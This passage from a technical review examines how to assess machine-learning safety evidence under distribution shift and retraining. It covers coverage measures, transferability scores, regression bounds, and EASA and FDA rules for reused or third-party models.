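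If the target data contain 50 pairs of conditions, such as "night and rain", and the source data lack five of them, the result is 0.1. Despite the word "coverage", a lower number is better, because it means that a smaller share of the target's pairs is missing from the source. The result also depends on which dataset is the source and which is the target, because a varied dataset can contain every pair in a narrow one but not the reverse.

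The intuition in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) is that a smaller coverage difference should mean higher accuracy on the target. The paper presents such measures as research tools and leaves it to later work to determine which are useful for assurance.

### Satellite images from California

The best-known example is a model that classifies satellite images by whether they contain an aircraft. Kuhn describes two datasets, one of 21,151 images from Southern California and one of 10,849 images from Northern California. A model trained on the larger southern set lost accuracy in the north, but one trained on the smaller northern set lost none in the south.

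The twelve features in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) are the average and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. Each feature has three bins. The team counted only pairs that join one feature value to the correct answer, "plane" or "no plane", so there are 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

| Trained on | Moved to | Target pairs missing from the training data | Loss of accuracy |
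|---|---|---|---|
| South | North | 8 of 67 (12%) | Yes |
| North | South | 1 of 60 (2%) | No |

All nine missing pairs involve planes. The southern data had no planes in the darkest images, or in those with the most variation in red, blue, hue or brightness. These gaps are a plausible reason for the failure, and engineers can use them to decide what kind of image to collect.

Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues say in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that the measure could have predicted the result. But each pair includes the correct answer, so somebody would have had to label the northern images first. With those labels, the engineers could have run the model and measured its accuracy directly. They could have compared the image features alone without labels, but the 12 and 2 percent figures were not calculated that way.

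The result is also a single comparison that the researchers explained afterwards. A measure with no predictive value would have had a 50 percent chance of picking the right direction. The experiment does not show how large a difference is acceptable, so an engineer who found a 6 percent difference in another project would not know whether that was too much.

The missing pairs can't directly account for most of the errors either. The team found 146 northern images with a missing combination of five factors, including the answer. Any image with a missing pair also has a missing combination of five, so at most 146 images, or 1.3 percent of the northern set, contain a missing pair. The southern model was about 93 percent accurate in the north, so it made roughly 760 errors. Even if it failed on all 146 images, they would account for less than a fifth of its errors. The missing pairs may reflect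 a broader difference between the regions.

The team then added those 146 images to the southern training data, and accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 96 percent. Adding 146 random northern images gave 95 percent. With 157 images chosen by another version of the measure, accuracy was 97 percent, compared with 95 percent for random images. These comparisons are biased towards the chosen images, because moving them into the training data also removed them from the test set. If they were unusually hard, removing them could have raised accuracy by up to 1.3 points, enough to explain all of the one-point lead and much of the two-point lead.

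Cody and colleagues also tried a distance measure that needs no labels. They compressed the images with a pre-trained network, then compared the distance between the northern and southern images with the distances between parts of the southern data. On a scale where lower numbers mean further apart, the north-south average was −12.1 and the average within the south was −11.8. The spreads overlapped almost completely, so the average would have given little warning. Northern planes that the model missed were further from the southern data than those it found (−11.1 against −8.7), but for images without planes, the distance hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

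### Later tests of the measure

Cody and colleagues got a less favourable result in their rotated-digit experiment. They trained a network on upright digits and calculated the difference in both directions for each angle.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Rotated pairs missing from the upright data | Upright pairs missing from the rotated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
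| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

Neither direction of the calculation fits the results of both experiments. The direction that fitted the California result, shown in the third column, barely changes here while accuracy collapses. The opposite direction, shown in the last column, is the only measure that rises steadily here as accuracy falls. But in California it would have given the wrong prediction, with 2 percent for the transfer that failed and 12 percent for the one that succeeded.

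Missing pairs helped to identify the harder images at each angle, but they are a poor guide to overall accuracy. At 15 degrees, the network correctly classified 96 percent of images whose pairs all appeared in the training data and 81 percent of images with at least one missing pair. At 90 degrees, 32 percent of images had a missing pair, so an engineer who assumed that the same rates would hold would predict an accuracy of 91 percent, but the actual accuracy was 17 percent.

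The results on the digits also cast doubt on using the measure to choose images for retraining. Fine-tuning only on images with missing pairs did not improve accuracy at the steeper angles, and mixing such images into a random sample gave worse results than using the random sample alone. Sampling more broadly from the regions where those images occurred did help.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, acknowledge that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage depends heavily on the dataset. They propose transforming the features with metric learning, which moves examples of different classes further apart, and then dividing the new features into bins. They tested this on six small datasets, including measurements of wine, rice and tumours, with combinations of two, three and four factors. In each of the 18 cases, they compared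 the original features with the best of three transformations. The transformed features separated correct from incorrect answers better in ten cases, equally well in five and worse in three, all on the rice dataset.

This is weaker support than it seems. The transformations used the labels of all the data, including test labels that developers would not have before deployment. Choosing the best of three methods after seeing the results also makes the repair look better than it is. And the team measured the difference in the direction that had worked for digits, as the share of training combinations missing from a group of test examples. A small group will lack more combinations than a large one even if it is a random sample, and an accurate model's wrong answers are always the smaller group. The difference between the wrong and right answers grew with accuracy, as it would if group size were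 the cause.

Choosing better features may help more. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, warn that including unimportant features or omitting important ones can make coverage misleading. They describe checking features by training a model on data that excludes a certain combination of conditions, then comparing its results on images with and without that combination. For another set of aircraft images, image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both false alarms and missed aircraft. Season affected only missed aircraft, and maximum camera angle affected neither. The method requires training a new model for each excluded combination, but it gives engineers evidence for their choice of features.

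### Scores that rank source models

Developers often want to know instead which of several pre-trained models to start from. Fine-tuning all of them would answer this but takes a lot of compute. A transferability score takes much less, and uses labelled target data to estimate how the models would rank after fine-tuning.

*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score that requires running the target data through the source model only once. The model gives each target image a probability for each source class. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often each source class occurs with each target label, then uses those estimates to predict the target labels. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

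Suppose a model has only two labels, "statue" and "tree", and half of the target images contain pedestrians. If the model assigns "statue" a probability of 0.9 for every image with a pedestrian and 0.1 for every other image, then the estimated probability of a pedestrian given "statue" is 0.9. The predicted probability of the correct target label is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the LEEP score is ln 0.82 = −0.20. A model that assigns both labels a probability of 0.5 for every image has a lower score, ln 0.5 = −0.69.

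LogME, another popular score, uses the model's internal features instead of the classes it was originally trained on. It measures how well weighted sums of those features fit the target labels, averaged over many possible sets of weights. A model therefore scores badly if only a few finely tuned sets of weights fit the labels. Both scores depend on the models' ranking staying largely the same after fine-tuning.

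Researchers check the resulting order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the right order, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are. Many studies use a version that gives more weight to the best models. *LogME* (2021) reported values from 0.48 to 1.00, but each of the three perfect results came from ranking only four models, which a random order would get right one time in 24.

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, found that the usual benchmark makes transferability scores look better than they are. The benchmark compares 11 image networks, including large and small versions of the same design, and the large ones nearly always perform best. LogME had an average weighted tau of 0.57, the best of six scores. A fixed ranking based mainly on size, which ignored the target data, averaged 0.91. Another score, NLEEP, reached 0.84 on pictures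 of pets but −0.51 on aircraft. With only one network of each design, every score fell below 0.6 on most of the datasets.

Results in medicine are mixed. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a tau of about 0.83 for LogME on two collections of surgical videos, but about −0.19 for TransRate, slightly worse than a random order. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues tested seven scores on eight medical datasets in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026). They drew random subsets with the same class proportions and found that small changes in the target data reordered the models. Overall, the scores agreed poorly with the results of fine-tuning. The correct order also depended on whether the team measured accuracy or AUC, so a developer has to decide which performance measure matters before choosing a score.

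Singh and Claßen and their colleagues tested conventional image networks, so their results give little evidence of how well the scores rank foundation models. Applying the scores to those models also takes extra work. LEEP needs a model that was trained to predict a set of classes, which many foundation models were not, so NLEEP sorts the target images into artificial groups instead. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a model that outlines organs in a scan gives thousands of labelled points per scan instead of one label, so the calculation has to use a sample of them.

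A good ranking on the target data could still hide an important difference between models. A score calculated from one hospital's labelled images would probably not rank the pathology model Phikon above the newer Phikon-v2, even though Phikon-v2 depends more on which medical centre an image came from.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled target data. One uses the model's confidence. If the model is right on 95 percent of labelled test images, engineers find the confidence level that 95 percent of those images exceed. The estimated accuracy on the target data is the percentage of target images that exceed the same level. The method assumes a given level of confidence means the same thing on the test and target data.

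This assumption fails in the earlier example of a hospital where every score is 0.2 lower. Sick patients score 0.4 instead of 0.6, which is just as far from the threshold of 0.5 but on the wrong side. Healthy patients score 0.1 instead of 0.3, which is further from the threshold. If confidence is measured by distance from the threshold, it doesn't fall for any patient, so the estimated accuracy stays at 100 percent. If half of the patients are sick, the true accuracy is 50 percent.

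Another method is to train two models separately and measure how often they disagree on the new data. If two models disagree on an image, at least one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 10 percent means that at least one model has an error rate of 5 percent or more. But two models can also agree on the same wrong answer, so a low disagreement rate does not show that either model is accurate unless the developers assume that the models' errors are sufficiently independent.

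Developers can also use agreement to locate the line in "accuracy on the line" without labels. For many pairs of models, they plot agreement in the original setting against agreement in the new one, and assume that accuracy follows the same line. The method fails if accuracy does not follow a line that slopes upwards, as with the pneumonia networks whose ranking reversed in Indiana.

Rosenfeld and Garg's critic is a stronger version of the same idea because it searches for a model that disagrees as much as possible. It also has the weakness that Marchant and colleagues identified, which is that an estimate may look safe only because the search was poor.

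The results of *Humanity's First Exam* showed that large models do not necessarily make independent errors either. If two models give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers makes it look reliable.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

Suppose a car's camera would record exactly the same images in two cities, but only one city's rules count electric-scooter riders as pedestrians. Riders appear in 4 percent of the images, and the car's pedestrian detector ignores them but is otherwise perfect. Its error rate is 4 percent in the city that counts riders as pedestrians and 0 in the other.

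Any estimator that works without labels receives the same model, source data and new images in both cities, so it must give the same estimate for both. That estimate will be wrong by at least two percentage points in one of them. More images cannot help, because they would also be identical in both cities. The same problem can occur without a change in the rules if the labelled source data do not determine the correct answer for some new kind of object.

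An estimator can still work well for the shifts developers usually encounter. But its performance on past shifts is evidence about a new one only if the new shift is similar to them, and judging that similarity was the original problem.

### From a ranking to a failure rate

A safety case needs an upper limit on how often a model fails, which even a perfect ranking does not provide. If three detectors miss 2, 3 and 5 percent of pedestrians, a score can rank them correctly even though none is good enough. The size of a score is also little help. Singh and colleagues found that a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points on the same dataset.

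Accuracy estimates are at least in the right units, but they are far too imprecise. An error of one percentage point would be excellent for choosing between models, but it is 100 times the failure rate permitted by a target of one failure in 10,000.

These methods are more useful for deciding what to test. A warning from any of them takes little effort to check, and engineers can use a list of missing combinations to decide which images to collect first. False reassurance is more dangerous, so a good score should not reduce the amount of testing. A carmaker with a dozen pre-trained models could use LogME to choose a few for fine-tuning. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 in a new city, the carmaker would still need to test a model without a failure on about 30,000 independent labelled images from that city, none of them used in the ranking.

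## How much of the safety evidence can be kept when a model is reused or retrained?

Strictly, a test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so no earlier result applies once developers retrain it. If a carmaker tests its detector on 30,000 images from a new city and then retrains it, the results describe the old version. Even repeating the same training with a new random seed can change a model a great deal, as Paramkusham found with a language model's refusals.

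Some safety evidence is quick to replace after a model is retrained. At ten images a second, a retrained SMIRK detector could process all 135,139 pedestrian images from the developers' test in under four hours. Fresh test images, expert inspections and miles on real roads take much more time and effort. A company that retrains its model every month can't drive 69 million clean miles for each version, so it needs to know which parts of the old safety case still hold.

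### Transfer assurance

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding how much safety evidence can be kept when a model is reused or retrained. Under current practice, developers would have to repeat the whole AMLAS process after any retraining. The researchers want the repeated work to be proportional to the change, and call this transfer assurance, by analogy with transfer learning.

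The procedure starts before the system goes into use, when engineers identify what changes would invalidate each assumption and piece of evidence in the safety case. They then design runtime monitors to detect those changes and record the reasons for each monitor.

A safety case for a speech-recognition model might state that the training data consist of adult voices. Nobody has shown that the model meets its safety requirements for other voices, so the system needs a monitor that detects when a speaker is not an adult.

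In another of the team's examples, a model classifies objects with an accuracy of 0.87 and encounters a certain kind of object once in ten hours. If that accuracy applies to these objects, the model gets one wrong about every 77 hours. If the objects become twice as common, the interval falls to about 38 hours, although the model has not changed. A monitor can count the encounters, but it needs time to detect a change. If the encounters are independent and the count is accurate, a monitor that triggers at 16 or more encounters in 100 hours has a 5 percent chance of triggering at the old rate and an 84 percent chance at the doubled rate.

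Monitoring the model's accuracy is harder, because nobody labels the images during operation. Picardi and colleagues suggest using other information to find likely errors. A car on a British motorway is unlikely to pass a 30 mph sign, so if the model reports one while GPS places the car on a motorway, the report is probably wrong. If a road-sign model is less accurate in fog, a simple moisture sensor could indicate when its accuracy is likely to fall.

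When a monitor triggers, people have to judge how the change affects the safety case. Picardi and colleagues do not expect this step to be automatic. If children started using the speech system, its developers would have three main options:

- **Restrict use.** They limit the system to adults and add the restriction to the safety case.
- **Update the argument.** They test the existing model on children's voices and, if it meets its requirements, revise the safety case to include children.
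- **Retrain.** They add recordings of children, retrain some or all of the model, and repeat the parts of AMLAS that the change affects. The new safety case has new assumptions, so they also revise the monitors.

A monitor can miss the change it is supposed to detect, as the miss rates of out-of-distribution detectors showed. Engineers also can't derive a monitor from an assumption that nobody wrote down. If the speech team had never recorded that its speakers were adults, this procedure would not have led anyone to watch for children.

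Most of the saving would come from the retraining option, which is the least developed. Picardi and colleagues suggest that after a small update, engineers would have to justify the new data and labels but might not need new assurance work for the old data or the "frozen" parts of the model. They acknowledge having no strategy for partly assuring a model that learns in increments. They also give no guidance on when to collect more data, label subclasses or restrict use. Their paper presents a concept with short examples and leaves real applications to future work.

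### What frozen layers preserve

If developers freeze the early layers of a network and retrain only the last ones, the frozen layers compute the same features as before for any given image. The evidence about those layers therefore still partly holds, but it guarantees little about the retrained detector.

Suppose the frozen layers produce two features, one for a human outline and one for reflective material. For a set of daytime pedestrians, engineers have established that the outline feature is always between 0.8 and 1.0 and the reflection feature between 0.1 and 0.3. The detector reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 1.

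- The old last layer computes 2 × outline − 1 × reflection. The lowest possible score is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, so the detector finds everyone in the set.
- Developers retrain the last layer to reduce false alarms from reflective signs, and it now computes 2 × outline − 3 × reflection. The lowest possible score is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, so the detector may miss some of the same people.

The established ranges are still correct, but the conclusion that the detector finds everyone no longer follows from them. Engineers can still use the ranges to check the new layer with one line of arithmetic instead of examining the whole network again.

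Evidence about frozen layers carries over only for the kinds of input that engineers have already studied. At night, for example, the outline feature might drop to 0.3 and the reflection feature rise to 0.9. The frozen layers have not changed, but nobody has examined how they process such images.

| Evidence in the old safety case | If only the last layer changes | If every layer changes |
|---|---|---|
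| Where the old data came from and how people labelled them | Survives | Survives |
| Whether the old data represent operation | Survives if operation has not changed | Survives if operation has not changed |
| Features computed for images already studied | Survives | Lapses |
| Inputs that the features cannot tell apart | Survives, as a known weakness | Lapses |
| Confidence thresholds and calibration | Lapses | Lapses |
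| Failure rate | Lapses | Lapses |

Engineers should also confirm that the frozen layers have not changed. Many image networks rescale their features using running averages, which training software may keep updating even when the weights are fixed. Running a few hundred old images through the original and retrained networks and comparing the features from these layers would reveal any change.

Picardi et al. want developers to choose a retraining method that reduces the assurance work. This could favour a model that is easier to argue for but performs worse. Li et al. and Kumar et al. reached opposite conclusions about which method works better under distribution shift, so developers need to compare the methods on their own task before freezing layers to save assurance work.

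### Failures that the old version did not have

A retrained model can have a lower failure rate and still fail in new places. SMIRK's detector missed pedestrians in 191 images in the developers' test. If a retrained version missed only 150, those could all be images that the old version got right. This matters if the rest of the system compensates for known weaknesses. For example, an extra sensor that covers the edge of the camera's view won't help with new misses in the middle.

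Engineers can count these regressions, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The count also lets them reuse part of the old statistical evidence, because

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + regression rate.

If the new version of a model fails on an input, either the old version also failed on it or the failure is a regression. Regressions can occur only where the two versions' outputs differ. Engineers can therefore run both versions on unlabelled images and label only the images where the outputs differ.

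Suppose the new version must fail on fewer than one image in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. The engineers allow one in 20,000 for the old version's failures and one in 20,000 for regressions, which are images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They also divide the 5 percent risk of a wrong conclusion equally between the two. Each bound then requires ln 40 / 0.00005, or about 74,000, independent tests. The old version must already have passed that many without a failure. The engineers then run both versions on 74,000 new images and must find no regressions. If the versions disagree on 0.2 percent of the images, people have to label about 150 of them. Testing the new version from scratch would require about 30,000 labelled images.

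This method works only if the old failure rate still applies, and companies often retrain because conditions have changed. A failure rate measured in summer is weak evidence for a detector retrained for its first winter. The method is better suited to routine updates in unchanged conditions. Even then, every update adds another regression rate to the bound, and after several updates it may be easier to test the current version from scratch.

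### Carrying a proof over

A formal proof can cover every input in a stated range, such as all versions of a photograph up to 10 percent brighter or darker. If the feature ranges in the earlier example came from such a proof, engineers could keep the proof for the frozen layers and check only the new last layer.

If every layer has changed, engineers can try to prove that the old and new versions' scores never differ by much. Suppose they have proved that a pedestrian's score from the old version stays at least 0.3 above the threshold throughout a given brightness range. If they can also prove that the two versions' scores never differ by more than 0.1 in that range, they can reuse the old proof to show that the new score stays at least 0.2 above the threshold. After three such updates, the guaranteed margin is zero and the engineers need a new proof from scratch.

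This approach is most promising when the change is small and deliberate, as when engineers convert a trained model to run on an aircraft's computer. EASA requires applicants to verify that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties, and expects this to require special methods, such as formal methods. Fine-tuning on data from a new city could change the scores by much more than the margin. Even if it didn't, a proof about the brightness of old photographs would not cover a kind of pedestrian that doesn't appear in them.

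### Reusing tests and searches for failures

Some tools generate test inputs meant to make a particular model fail, for example by altering photographs. Generating these tests takes time, so developers would like to reuse them on the next model. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *GIST*, studied how much such reuse would miss.

The researchers used networks that classify small images and others that classify film reviews. For each network, they generated tests and grouped the failures by type, so that nearly identical mistakes would count only once. They then ran tests generated for other networks and measured how many of the same types these revealed. To choose which tests to reuse, they looked for networks whose internal features or answers were most similar to those of the new network.

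| Reused test sets | Share of the new network's failure types revealed |
|---|---|
| One well-chosen set | about 20–45% |
| Four well-chosen sets | about 60–80% |

Most of the improvement came from using more test sets. Four sets chosen at random did nearly as well as sets chosen by similarity, which added at most about nine percentage points. Tests made for a closely related design often revealed more than tests made for a very different one.

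The time saved depends on how many models the developers test. Generating altered images for one image network took 2,000 to 8,000 seconds, while choosing existing sets took 20 seconds or less. But the method first needed nearly 10,000 seconds of preparation to work with failure types, so it was not worthwhile for a single new network.

Reused tests are therefore a quick first check. Even four reused sets missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the failure types that new tests would have revealed, and the missed types may include faults that the latest training introduced. All the networks in each comparison had learned the same task, so the results do not show what happens when a model is moved to a different task. Because the tools search for failures, the tests do not follow the operational profile and cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

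Other tools search for a sequence of events that leads to an accident. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, simulated a car with a blind spot approaching a pedestrian. The search program controls the pedestrian and learns by trial and error which movements lead to a collision. It also gets a small reward for choosing likely movements, because an accident that requires bizarre behaviour is less informative.

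They then improved the car in ten steps, narrowing its blind spot from 30 degrees to 6. Instead of starting a new search for each version, they combined all the earlier searches with a new one and let the program learn which to rely on in each situation. For some versions, the combined search nearly matched the best performance of a fresh search in less than a tenth of the training steps. In a simpler grid game, it saved up to half the training steps.

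Reuse worked less well when the systems differed more. When the grid game's layouts differed, the combined search needed more steps than a fresh one. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by having the program learn to translate old solutions to the new layout, which cut the number of steps by up to half.

When most of the previous search network was frozen and only its last layer was retrained, the search failed to match a fresh one in three of the four experiments. This is dangerous for a safety case because a search that finds fewer accidents makes the car look safer. Engineers can rely on any accident that a reused search finds, since they can replay it. If the reused search finds none, they should run a fresh search before treating the result as evidence of safety.

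### What EASA lets applicants keep

Before reusing any trained model, an applicant following EASA's concept paper must assess whether the model's intended behaviour, operational design domain, performance and documentation suit the new use. The safety evidence the applicant can keep then depends on what has changed.

Very little of the safety evidence can be kept in transfer learning. EASA describes how developers freeze early layers and retrain the rest, but it still applies nearly all its objectives for data, training and implementation to the new model. It allows some credit for earlier work on explaining the original model, and possibly an exemption from one data-preparation objective. A developer who froze 90 percent of a network would have to meet almost the same objectives as one who retrained all of it.

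The concept paper allows more credit for earlier work after some other changes to an approved model. A table with 50 entries, most of them single objectives, shows where an applicant can take this credit.

| Change | Example | Entries where earlier work can count |
|---|---|---|
| New installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | 12 of 50 |
| New application | A model that detects aircraft has to detect drones | 0 of 50 |
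| New development environment | Developers update the model with a newer version of the training software | 17 of 50 |
| New hardware | The same model runs on a different computer | 30 of 50 |

If the hardware changes, the applicant can keep most of the work on data and all 15 training objectives in the table, but has to verify the model again on the new computer. If the airport changes, the applicant can keep much of the work on requirements, but has to collect data that covers the differences and repeat most of the training objectives. In every case, the applicant must check again that the datasets and the operational design domain are appropriate.

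These rules are strict about frozen layers, but the two-feature example supports them. A less strict rule would need a reliable way to tell which failures a new last layer could cause, and Picardi and colleagues list partial assurance as an open problem.

Applicants who start from an existing model must also identify and deactivate the functions they do not need, a requirement that fits neural networks less well. In ordinary software, a programmer can switch off an unused module. In a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, replacing the last layer removes the unwanted answers but keeps the features that produced them. Yellow circles misled Salman and colleagues' fine-tuned network because it had kept such a feature. It is hard to see how an applicant could show that such a function is inactive.

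EASA offers the concept paper as guidance until formal rules are available. It proposed such rules in NPA 2025-07, which it wrote in response to the AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), extensions to generative models and reinforcement learning would come later. An applicant who wants to adapt a large language model for the cockpit will therefore probably have to wait for one of these extensions.

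Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

### Approving changes in advance

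Under US medical-device rules, a manufacturer can instead ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If a later update follows the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new FDA submission for it.

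An early example is Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to help medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its manufacturer used such a plan to prepare for future modifications.

A plan of this kind preserves the regulator's approval of a procedure. The old model's test results don't carry over, so each new version still has to pass the tests in the plan. This seems a better basis for frequent updates than an argument about frozen layers, because nobody has to predict what retraining will do.

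Like any test set, though, the tests can become less reliable as developers reuse them on successive versions. A sound plan would therefore include a supply of new test data as well as a pass mark.

### Models from another company

A change control plan assumes that the manufacturer knows what it is changing, which is less certain if the model came from another company. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* (St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues) reports that the medical AI standards being drafted in Europe and internationally do not cover pre-trained models from third parties. China issued a standard for such models in medical devices, YY/T 1833.5, in 2024.

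Without a dedicated standard, manufacturers can treat a pre-trained model as "software of unknown provenance", which medical software rules already use as a category for components developed elsewhere. St John Lynch and colleagues argue that the usual controls for this category are inadequate because they do not address risks such as biased or poisoned training data.

Manufacturers also seem unsure how to classify pre-trained models. At an industry conference in Boston in October 2025, the researchers gave a short quiz to 44 people. Thirty percent said they used pre-trained models to develop their products, and 9 percent did not know whether they did. Thirty-four percent classed such a model as software of unknown provenance, and 43 percent called it an AI component. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but a company that doesn't know whether it uses a pre-trained model can't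 assess what its product inherits from that model.

A model can also be reused more than once. St John Lynch and colleagues describe TELL, an application that assesses cognitive problems from language tasks. Its developers started from RoBERTa, a general language model, and trained the application in Spanish. The same technology is to be the basis of MemoryTell, an English-language application that looks for memory problems. Slang, accent and shades of meaning differ between the languages, so a pattern that indicates a problem in one may be normal in the other. The safety case for MemoryTell would have to address the assumptions from both RoBERTa and the Spanish training.

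### When the supplier does not disclose its data

If a model supplier provides too little information, the device manufacturer is responsible for assessing the risks. The Consumer Technology Association, a US trade group, has asked the FDA to clarify what model suppliers must do, while arguing that suppliers should not have to follow the quality-system rules for device makers. Suppliers may also disclaim clinical use. Microsoft, for example, warns that its healthcare models are for research and development and are not designed for clinical use as is.

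EASA divides the work for an off-the-shelf model in a similar way. An applicant can use the supplier's documentation to meet several of the training objectives, but has to meet them by other means if the documentation is inadequate. In either case, the applicant also has to prepare a test dataset and evaluate the finished model on it.

A developer with no access to the supplier's data can still establish some things:

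- **Performance in the new setting.** The developer can test the model on labelled images taken after the supplier finished training it. The supplier cannot have trained on those images, although it may have used older pictures of the same streets.
- **Sensitivity to suspected shortcuts.** The developer can add suspicious patterns to test images, as Salman and colleagues did.
- **The identity of the model.** The developer can keep a fixed copy and check before each release that it is the one the engineers tested. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and can change it without notice, the test evidence may lapse without the developer knowing.

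None of this rules out a planted fault that appears only when an attacker supplies the right pattern, or shows whether the supplier's data contained enough children, night scenes or patients from a particular group. The developer can test for gaps in the data, but only the ones they think to look for.

When the source data are unavailable, St John Lynch and colleagues recommend that manufacturers base verification on the worst case. For a pedestrian detector, that could mean assuming the camera model fails just as someone steps into the road, then showing that a radar-based braking system or a lower speed limit would keep the risk acceptable. If the rest of the car cannot compensate, the carmaker needs to find a supplier that discloses more or train its own model from scratch, as the SMIRK team did.
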